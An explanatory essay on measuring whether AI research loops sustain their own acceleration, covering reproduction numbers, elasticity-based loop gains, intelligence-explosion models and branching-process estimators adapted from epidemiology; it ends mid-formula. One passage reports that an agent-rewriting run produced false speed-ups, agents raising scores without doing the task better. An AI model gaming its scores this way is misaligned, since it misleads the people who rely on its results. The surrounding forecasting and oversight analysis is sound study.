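# Detecting whether an automated AI research loop has become self-sustaining

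## What it means for an AI research loop to sustain itself

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. They write the code that trains new models, run experiments and review results, and each new model then does the same work somewhat better. This cycle, called the research loop, still involves people and draws on outside computing power and money. The loop sustains its own acceleration if progress would keep getting faster even if the human labor, computing power and money going into it were held fixed.

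The pace of progress alone doesn't show whether a loop sustains itself. According to an investigation by the non-profit METR, summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capability at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Shortly before METR published, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) put rough numbers into a model of AI research and found the feedback still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Both findings can be right, because progress can also speed up when people add more staff and chips. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Only when people stop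 adding these inputs can we tell whether the loop sustains the acceleration itself.

### One turn of the loop

A single improvement, such as a change to the training procedure that gets the same result from less computing power, starts as an idea, and this is the stage where AI contributes least reliably. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its own work, Anthropic describes a test using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude model judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its successor of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.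 *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind their own unpublished papers and graded the results. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

The next step is writing code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The step after that is running the experiment. Anthropic gives each new model the same small training program and asks the model to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. By comparison, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speed-ups of real training.

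Evaluation determines whether the change is kept. AI does some of this work too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. People still review code, but they cannot keep up with the volume, so their review has become a new bottleneck. Changes that pass go into the training run for the next model. AI systems could help monitor these runs, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on how well they do it.

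The loop closes at deployment, when the company gives the new model to its own researchers, who use it to develop ideas, write code and run experiments. An improvement doesn't reach this stage if it fails evaluation or makes a chatbot more pleasant without making it better at research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls the share of the potential gain that gets through the whole process "operational closure". A laboratory full of people can score high on this measure if it checks and adopts AI contributions efficiently, while a highly autonomous one can score low if its output keeps failing the checks. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Under Burtsev's definition, it is the whole organisation, including its people and computers.

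### Good's machine and Fermi's pile

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, before any system could test it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's argument has a quantitative gap, because the better machine may face harder problems and its extra ability may not be enough to overcome them.

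*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference between a process that levels off and one that keeps growing with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction's growth depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. As Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off. After a further pull of twelve inches, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from analogy, since uranium is not intelligent and does not work around obstacles, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI research loop.

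The corresponding quantity for AI research is the reproduction number, the average number of further improvements that one improvement causes in the next cycle. The loop is subcritical below 1, critical at 1, and supercritical above 1. If 100 improvements each cause 0.8 more on average, the next cycle brings 80, the one after that 64, and the total approaches 500, including the original 100. At a reproduction number of 1.1, the cycles bring 100, 110, 121 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If each improvement raises capability by about the same percentage, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate when the number of improvements per cycle is constant, and the growth rate increases when that number rises.

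Outside input muddies the picture, as the last column here shows.

| Cycle | 0.8 each, no outside input | 1.1 each, no outside input | 0.8 each, plus 100 from outside every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 110 | 180 |
| 2 | 64 | 121 | 244 |
| 3 | 51 | 133 | 295 |
| 5 | 33 | 161 | 369 |
| 10 | 11 | 259 | 457 |
| 20 | 1 | 673 | 495 |

For the first sixteen cycles, the subcritical loop with outside help produces more improvements per cycle than the supercritical loop without it. The subcritical loop then levels off at about 500 improvements per cycle, 400 of which descend from the previous cycle. A loop in which AI is responsible for four fifths of all improvements could therefore still die out without outside help.

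### Four claims that often pass for one

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them often turns up in support of another.

The mildest claim is that AI helps AI research. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies feed back into their own production in some way. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that coding assistants are transforming research but argues that no fast takeoff follows.

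Full automation concerns who does the work. Anthropic uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may go on employing human researchers after AI can match them at equal cost, because adoption is slow or the law requires it. More importantly, a laboratory with no people in it could still slow down if each discovery took more effort than the last and each new model's extra skill did not make up for it. Good passed over this possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

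Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on the balance between those two forces. It does not require full automation. People can still fill essential roles, as long as progress can speed up without adding more people.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense of capability going to infinity in finite time. Simple models produce this if the feedback stays above the threshold permanently, which is probably why people confuse crossing the threshold with an explosion. But the feedback can weaken. For example, if the low-level routines that run on AI chips already reach 50 per cent of their possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Burtsev likewise finds that a loop can cross the threshold, amplify its gains for a while and then drop back below it as the opportunities within one research approach run out.

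Anthropic's 80 per cent of merged code is strong evidence for the mildest of these claims and says rather little about self-sustaining acceleration.

### What there is to measure

Ideally, an observer would hold people, chips and money fixed and watch what happens to the research loop. No company is likely to run that experiment for long, so the evidence has to come from records kept for other reasons.

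Lineages of agent versions are the most direct example. In some experiments, an AI agent proposes a change to an agent's code, runs the changed version, scores it, and stores it in an archive from which later attempts start. If the archive records which version each new one came from, it forms a family tree, and one can count each version's offspring. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese-language survey of this work by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), describes AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another's code and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. Eight days is a short record, and the run also produced false speed-ups, a case of the common problem of agents raising their scores without doing the task better. Rewriting an agent's code is also only one part of the loop, because it doesn't produce a new model.

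Capability scores reflect the whole loop but provide few data points. The usual measure is an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gains a data point for a company only when that company releases a model. The change between releases can be small. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one unit above Claude Opus 4.7. The change can also be large for reasons unrelated to feedback. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that the model had used more computing power, in which case later models might fall back towards the old pace. Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because that was about the longest its tasks could measure.

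Measures of researcher productivity try to capture the step in the loop where AI output becomes research input. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out one reading of that answer, in which AI is as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thinks this is very unlikely. METR (2026) also judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness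 and framing of its questions. Companies have better records, but outsiders rarely see them. For example, Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

### Ways of being wrong

When a record is short, the estimated reproduction number can exceed 1 by chance. If an archive holds 50 improvements that led to 55 more, the estimate is 1.1, which looks supercritical. But if the further improvements arise independently and at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of uses) runs from about 0.8 to 1.4. That range includes values at which a loop dies out and values at which it grows without bound. Ruling out a value of 1 when the estimate is 1.1 would take more than 400 parent improvements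 if they were independent. Real improvements seldom are, so the number needed is probably higher.

A false alarm is an announcement that the loop has become self-sustaining when it has not, and a miss is a failure to detect that it has. Requiring stronger evidence before an announcement reduces false alarms but causes more misses and a longer detection delay, which is the time between the loop becoming self-sustaining and the announcement.

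Some of that delay comes from the loop's own slow growth rather than from statistics. Just above the threshold, a loop amplifies its gains very slowly, and Burtsev concludes that it may at first look no different from ordinary acceleration. The speed also depends on the generation time, which is the delay between an improvement and the further improvements it causes. The reaction in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same reproduction number and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Burtsev's example scenarios assume a generation time of half a year for AI research. With that delay, a loop with a reproduction number of 1.5 doubles its improvements per cycle in about ten months. At 1.1 it takes more than three and a half years, and at 1.02 more than seventeen.

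## The threshold as a number

Counting further improvements works when they come in separate, comparable units, as neutrons do. Research improvements rarely come in such units, so the two 2026 papers that turned the threshold into a formula use rates of progress instead. Burtsev uses the mathematics of stability to ask whether a small lead in capability grows or fades with each pass through the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues use the economics of growth to ask whether better algorithms make progress faster. The two conditions look quite different but have the same threshold.

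### Following a small lead round the loop

Burtsev measures capability by what work costs. Take a fixed set of tasks, with fixed prices and a fixed standard of quality, and compare the cheapest way to do each task today with the cheapest way at some starting date. Capability, x, is the weighted average of the natural logarithm of that cost reduction. When every task becomes half as expensive, x goes up by 0.69. Capability grows at the rate

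dx/dt = r · f(x) · exp[Φ(x(t − τ))]

The first factor, r, is the baseline pace that people, chips and money would achieve without AI help. The second, f(x), shrinks as the easier discoveries run out. The last is the boost from AI assistance, which depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, where τ is the generation time. With no feedback, Φ is zero and the boost is 1.

The threshold depends on how strongly the last two factors respond to a small rise in x. The hardening rate, σ, is the proportional fall in f per unit of x. The recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of x if the whole benefit gets through. Only a share χ, the operational closure, gets through, so the actual proportional rise is χa per unit of x.

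Now suppose a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Call the lead ξ, and let v be the speed at which capability was rising along that path. Research slows at once, because the remaining problems are harder, and this subtracts vσξ from the speed. After the delay τ, the better AI reaches the researchers and adds vχa times the lead as it stood then:

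dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ)

A lead that grows or shrinks at a constant proportional rate λ has the form e^(λt). Substituting this gives what mathematicians call the characteristic equation:

λ + vσ = vχa · e^(−λτ)

If λ is zero, the lead neither grows nor fades, and the equation reduces to σ = χa. That is why Burtsev defines the reproduction number as

R_AI = χa / σ

When R_AI is above 1, the right side of the characteristic equation is larger than the left at λ = 0. As λ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet at a positive λ and the lead grows. When R_AI is below 1, feedback adds less to any lead than hardening removes, so the lead dies out.

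The threshold does not depend on the speed v or the delay τ. Doubling the staff speeds everything up, including the hardening, but does not change R_AI unless the extra people also change the gain or the closure.

Speed and delay still determine how soon anyone could notice a crossing. Close to the threshold,

λ ≈ vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσ · R_AI · τ)

which passes smoothly through zero as R_AI passes through 1. (Just below the threshold, the same root makes a lead fade very slowly, which is the basis of the warning signs known as critical slowing down.) However fast research runs, λ can't exceed ln(R_AI)/τ. For an R_AI of 1.1 and a half-year delay, this ceiling matches the earlier doubling time of just over three and a half years. At a more ordinary pace, doubling takes longer. If research makes further ideas three times as hard to find each year, so that vσ is about 1.1, the doubling time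 is about ten years.

### The same question in elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues track algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level of capability. Efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 on one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019. They then ask how the efficiency already achieved affects the amount of new efficiency discovered each year.

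The total elasticity is the sum of two effects. First, past discoveries change how hard the next ones are, which gives a direct elasticity, d. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. The elasticity of this second effect is the product of the elasticities of its steps, because each step multiplies the percentage change from the one before.

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a total elasticity of 1, because the growth rate of efficiency is the efficiency added per year divided by existing efficiency. Suppose existing efficiency doubles. With a total elasticity of 0.5, the efficiency added per year rises by 41 per cent, so the growth rate falls by 29 per cent. With a total elasticity of 1.2, the efficiency added per year rises 2.3-fold, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent without any extra people or chips.

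To get something closer to measurable, Cunningham and colleagues bundle human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into one quantity, research effort. Let e be the elasticity of discovery to research effort, q the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and c the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The condition is then

d + e · q · c > 1

Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives the loop gain:

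G = [e / (1 − d)] × q × c > 1

The division is valid only if d is below 1, that is, if past discoveries alone are not enough to sustain an acceleration. Estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors put d well below 1.

The factor in brackets is the return to research, which can be estimated from past growth rates. If effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency grew by 5 per cent a year while effort grew by 10 per cent, the return would be about a half. This estimate assumes steady growth, so it becomes unreliable once feedback starts to change the growth rate. The middle factor, q, is the one with almost no direct evidence, which is one reason the finding that feedback is still too weak is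 only rough.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the special case of full automation, with AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many of them run, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, q × c equals 1, and the outcome depends only on the return to research. In the paper's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

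### Where the two conditions meet

To compare the formulas, let x be the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and ignore the delay. Discoveries per year are then A multiplied by dx/dt. When A rises by one per cent, the A in that product rises by one per cent, f falls by σ per cent and the boost from AI rises by χa per cent. So

total elasticity = 1 + χa − σ

This exceeds 1 exactly when χa exceeds σ, which is when R_AI exceeds 1. The direct elasticity d is 1 − σ and the route through AI contributes χa, so the loop gain G is χa/σ, which equals R_AI under these assumptions.

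The total elasticity is a different number, and away from the threshold the gap can be large.

| Hardening σ | Feedback χa | R_AI and G | Total elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two research groups could therefore estimate total elasticities of 1.1 and 1.5 for the same loop. The ratio is easier to compare between studies because it doesn't change if, for example, one study measures efficiency by its square. The same change halves the total elasticity's distance from 1.

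Neither number stays the same under a more drastic change of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so over the same period the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the scale. Anyone who claims that a loop has crossed the threshold has to say which scale they used, and preferably why it is the natural one for research ability.

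A general benchmark index might also miss a real crossing because it covers too much. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to be in the loop, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capability did not, for instance because data for the broad skills ran short.

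### Fast below the threshold, slow above it

Since speed cancels out of R_AI, a fast loop can be subcritical. Forethought works through a case in which the return to research is 0.7 and full automation starts with software doubling in a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the one before (41 days, then 55, 74 and 100). Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, so an outsider would find it hard to believe that the loop was subcritical.

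Burtsev also simulates the reverse case. The simulations set present capability at 0 and the limit of the current research approach at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks, is at 0.8. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), so it grows without limit as capability x approaches 1. Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as capability increases. The delay is half a year. Without feedback, the baseline pace would bring AGI in 24 years, in line with expert surveys that pointed to about 2050. Only the recursive gain differs between the scenarios. The peak values of R_AI below follow from these settings.

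| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the gains to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet establish their values. Comparing the rows still shows that a subcritical loop can matter a great deal, since feedback that never comes near the threshold brings ASI forward by 22 years.

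In the weakly supercritical row, R_AI rises above 1 when capability reaches about 0.11 and drops below it again at about 0.30, well short of AGI. By the equation, the speed of progress increases by less than one per cent over the roughly five years in between, which is too little for any capability index to distinguish from noise. The crossing also makes little difference to when AGI arrives. With a recursive gain of 2.8 instead of 3, R_AI peaks at 0.99 and so never crosses 1, but AGI arrives only about half a year later.

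The threshold of 1 is a precise mathematical boundary but a poor marker of how much AI is speeding things up. It is useful because a loop well above 1 behaves very differently from one well below it. In the rapid transition, R_AI is still above 1 when capability passes AGI and when it passes ASI less than half a year later.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another kind of temporary crossing, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Once AI has made the second process ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed has fallen from 100 units to 55. A one per cent improvement in that process used to raise overall efficiency by half a per cent, and now raises it by only 0.09 per cent. If the loop through this process started with a gain of 1.5, its gain is now about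 0.27, even though the AI is as good at improving the process as ever. Progress stalls until AI can help with the first process too.

They expect such spurts more in work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than in designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes more resources. An observer can therefore look at how widely an acceleration has spread, since one confined to a few easily verified parts of training is more likely to fade than one that has reached the rest.

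### Laboratories that are supercritical only together

Laboratories read each other's papers, use the same software and hire each other's staff, so an improvement at one can lead to further improvements at another. Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix. The diagonal holds each laboratory's own reproduction number, and the other entries hold what it gains from each of the others. For the network to be self-sustaining, the matrix's spectral radius must exceed 1. This is the factor by which the whole network's improvements eventually multiply each cycle.

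Take two laboratories in which every improvement leads to an average of 0.8 more in the same laboratory and 0.3 in the other.

| | Caused by an improvement at A | Caused by an improvement at B |
|---|---|---|
| Further improvements at A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Further improvements at B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If laboratory A starts with 100 improvements, the next cycle brings 80 at A and 30 at B, a total of 110. The cycle after that brings 73 at A and 48 at B, a total of 121. Improvements at either laboratory alone would die out, but the combined total grows by 10 per cent a cycle because the spectral radius is 1.1.

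For two laboratories with the same internal number, the spectral radius is that number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. Transfer therefore raises the radius only if it runs in both directions. If A publishes improvements that help B but learns nothing from B, the product is zero however much B copies, and the radius stays at 0.8, below the threshold.

Whether a contribution counts as outside input depends on which loop is being measured. An honest internal audit at A would count B's contribution as outside help and report a reproduction number of 0.8. That number would be right for A, whose progress would eventually die away if it cut itself off. But B's contribution is part of the industry's loop, so the same number would be misleading about whether AI research as a whole is self-sustaining.

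In Burtsev's simulations, whether laboratories share improvements matters more than a 20 per cent difference in research effort. Three closed laboratories, the best of them exactly at the threshold, take 6.1 years to get from the first AGI to the first ASI. Three laboratories in an open network, each subcritical and working with 20 per cent less research effort, take 2.8 years. In a third scenario, rival international blocs put in 20 per cent more effort than the closed laboratories but pass improvements on more slowly. They reach AGI earliest and then take 4.4 years to reach ASI. The transfer rates are invented, and different rates could change the ranking. The simulations do show that no single company's figures can establish whether the field's research loop is self-sustaining.

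The same mathematics covers feedback through money. Better AI raises a company's revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips make better AI. Chips bought this way no longer count as outside input, because revenue from the loop paid for them. Cunningham and colleagues add the economic routes to the loop gain, and the sum has to exceed 1. A software loop with a gain of 0.7 would need more than 0.3 from the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated such a combination. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 per cent automated, simulated growth became infinite within six years.

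### Why infinity needs vanishing delays

Models without delays often produce infinite results. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general version. If capability I always grows at a rate of at least k · I^p, for some constant k and a power p above 1, it becomes infinite within I₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)) units of time, where I₀ is the starting level. With k = 1, p = 2 and I₀ = 1, that takes at most one unit of time.

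Ord objects that a research loop advances in discrete steps, because a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Applying the same growth rule once per unit of time, adding I² at each step, gives a capability of 1, then 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The continuous model reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the stepwise model has reached 2. The stepwise model still grows much faster than exponentially, but its capability is finite at every step.

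If every cycle takes the same time, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain per cycle, because only finitely many cycles fit into any period. Ord shows that this can happen only if capability grows without bound over successive cycles and the lengths of the cycles add up to a finite total. The second condition is harder to meet. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total is infinite and there is no singularity, whatever happens within each cycle. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles fit into four years. Even small gains per cycle would then be enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985, with AI researchers that double the speed of the computers they run on and so halve the time to the next doubling.

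The argument applies to Burtsev's equation. With a fixed delay of half a year, AI assistance over the next half-year depends only on capability that already exists, so the gain in that period is finite, as it is in each later period. R_AI can therefore stay above 1 forever without producing an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms would also shorten experiments and training runs, and so generation times. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way, but thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero. The scaffolding around a model (the software that turns it into an agent) can be redesigned in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains should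 run out if the slow loops make no progress. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortens the cycle, settle into fast exponential growth once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally level off.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes another way that waiting limits the loop. In the usual models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But some computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, so a project can absorb only a limited amount of research effort at any given time. If the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve as fast as the effort grows, the standard threshold still applies. If they improve more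 slowly, the acceleration is weaker, and growth may settle at a higher but steady rate. A return to research estimated from years when researchers were scarce doesn't indicate whether this will happen.

The strict explosion is the wrong target for detection. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the entire future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. An elasticity above 1 over some range is only limited evidence for it. Growth could also be alarming without a singularity. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent. If that pattern continued with nobody adding inputs, it would be a self-sustaining acceleration, but it would not reach infinity at any date. Besides the elasticity itself, Ord suggests watching how it changes and how far the generation time can fall. Ord also proposes that governments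 might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

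## Estimating the reproduction number by counting improvements

Observers who lack good estimates of the loop gain's elasticities can instead count improvements in a laboratory's records or an archive of agent versions.

The mathematics comes from a question Francis Galton asked in the 1870s about how British peerage names survive or die out. By 1874 he and Henry Watson had the equation for the probability of extinction, but they overlooked the solution in which some names survive. T. E. Harris later named their model the Galton–Watson process and, according to *T. E. Harris and branching processes* (2011), wrote the first definitive book on such models.

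### Parents and offspring

In a Galton–Watson process, each member of a generation has a random number of offspring, which make up the next generation. These numbers are independent and follow the same probability distribution, with mean m. For a research loop, a parent is an improvement the laboratory has adopted, and its offspring are the later adopted improvements it made possible. For example, a faster training routine that leads to two further adopted changes has two offspring. An improvement still counts as a parent if it leads to no further adopted changes.

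Let Z₀ be the number of improvements at the start, Z₁ the number of their offspring, and so on. Harris's estimator of m divides all the offspring in the record by all the parents:

m̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / (Z₀ + Z₁ + … + Zₙ₋₁)

Most improvements appear in both sums, once as offspring and once as a parent. The ratio is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of m that makes the record most probable, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the offspring distribution. *On qualitative robustness of the Lotka–Nagaev estimator for the offspring mean* (2014) notes that it is still the maximum-likelihood estimate when the entire family tree is known. An observer who knows the size of each generation therefore doesn't need to know which improvement led to which.

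The tree does help in judging the precision of the estimate, whose variance is roughly σ²/N, where N is the number of parents and σ² is the variance of the offspring numbers. With the tree, σ² can be estimated using one data point per parent. Without it, σ² has to be estimated from the scatter of whole generations, so ten generations give only ten data points. Larédo and Tran (2020) give a formula for this second estimate in *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community*.

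Subtracting 1 from the estimator leaves

m̂ − 1 = (Zₙ − Z₀) / N

so the estimate is above 1 exactly when the last generation is larger than the first. The generations in between affect only how far from 1 it lies. That is a thin basis for deciding which side of the threshold a loop is on, particularly if the first or last generation was unusual.

### Ten chains counted two ways

Suppose engineers make ten improvements to an agent's code, the agent builds on them, and every later improvement descends from one of the ten. Suppose also that all ten chains of improvements eventually end.

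| Chains | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Size of each chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chains | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two chains | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| All ten | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 25 in total |

All 25 improvements count as parents, including those without offspring, and 15 of them are also offspring. The Harris estimate is 15/25, or 0.6.

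The other method uses only the sizes of the finished chains. If m is below 1, a founder's chain has on average 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) members. Turning this round gives

m̂ = 1 − 1/(mean chain size)

The mean size here is 2.5, so the estimate is again 0.6. The two formulas always agree for finished chains because both give the share of improvements that have a parent in the record.

The Harris estimate and the estimate from chain sizes disagree if the observer stops too soon. After generation 2, the record contains 21 improvements. The first 16 have had time to produce offspring and have produced 11, so the Harris estimate is 11/16, or 0.69. Treating the ten chains as finished would give 1 − 10/21, or 0.52, which is too low because two of them are still going. For disease outbreaks, *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* corrects for this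 by adjusting the probability of each cluster size for infections that came after the cut-off date. It is harder to know when a chain has finished in research, since a technique can go unused for years before someone builds on it.

Epidemiologists developed the chain method for diseases that spread only weakly between people. Mass vaccination aims to keep the reproduction number below 1, and Farrington, Kanaan and Gay (2003), in *Branching process models for surveillance of infectious diseases controlled by mass vaccination*, showed how to monitor that number from the size and duration of outbreaks, using measles in the United States. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, applied the method to monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Health teams there recorded 209 cases between 1980 and 1984. Of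 these, 147 came from animals, and each of those started a chain. The estimated reproduction number is therefore 1 − 147/209, or 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42. Tracing who infected whom gave the same estimate and interval.

Monkeypox cases later rose 20-fold. The total alone can't show whether the virus had begun to spread better between people or whether more people were catching it from animals. Chain sizes can help distinguish the two, because more infections from animals would start more chains, while better spread between people would make chains larger. Similarly, the size of a surge in AI improvements can't show whether people are contributing more of them or whether each improvement in the loop is leading to more.

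The chain estimate is always below 1, however large the chains are, so an estimate below 1 does not prove that the process is subcritical. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith point out that a few chains can all end by chance even when the true reproduction number is above 1. The confidence interval can therefore extend past 1.

### Following a value that changes

Both methods assume that m stays the same throughout the record, which is exactly what an observer waiting for a crossing can't assume. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, offer an alternative that needs only dated counts and the distribution of generation times. In the terms of a research loop, it is

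m_t = I_t / (w₁I_{t−1} + w₂I_{t−2} + …)

where I_t is the number of new improvements in period t, and w_s is the share of an improvement's offspring that arrive s periods after it. Suppose half arrive after one quarter of a year and half after two. If the last three quarters brought 22, 25 and 27 improvements, the denominator for the latest quarter is half of 25 plus half of 22, or 23.5, and the estimate is 27/23.5, or 1.15.

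This is the average number of offspring an improvement would have if present conditions lasted. The number that this quarter's improvements actually have will be known only later. Cori and colleagues compare the estimate to life expectancy in 2013, which statisticians can calculate from that year's death rates, whereas the actual life spans of people born that year will take a century to observe.

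Estimates for single periods vary widely, so the method averages over a window. The precision of the estimate depends on how many cases the window contains. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution (events occur independently at a constant average rate), 25 cases give a relative error of about 20 per cent and 400 cases give 5 per cent. In data from the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore, one-day windows gave estimates too erratic to show any trend. Four-week windows gave smooth estimates that took longer to fall below 1, and one week was a reasonable compromise. In the small 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo, four weeks passed before there were enough cases to start estimating.

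A few prolific parents can also raise the estimate temporarily. In Hong Kong's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, the estimate peaked at 12.2 and later at 2.6, both times when individual events had infected unusually many people. One widely useful research tool could similarly raise an estimate based on counting AI improvements, and the loop would appear to have become self-sustaining.

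Sometimes an observer knows only the growth rate, g, of the number of new improvements per year. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show that during steady exponential growth

1/m = ∫ e^(−ga) w(a) da
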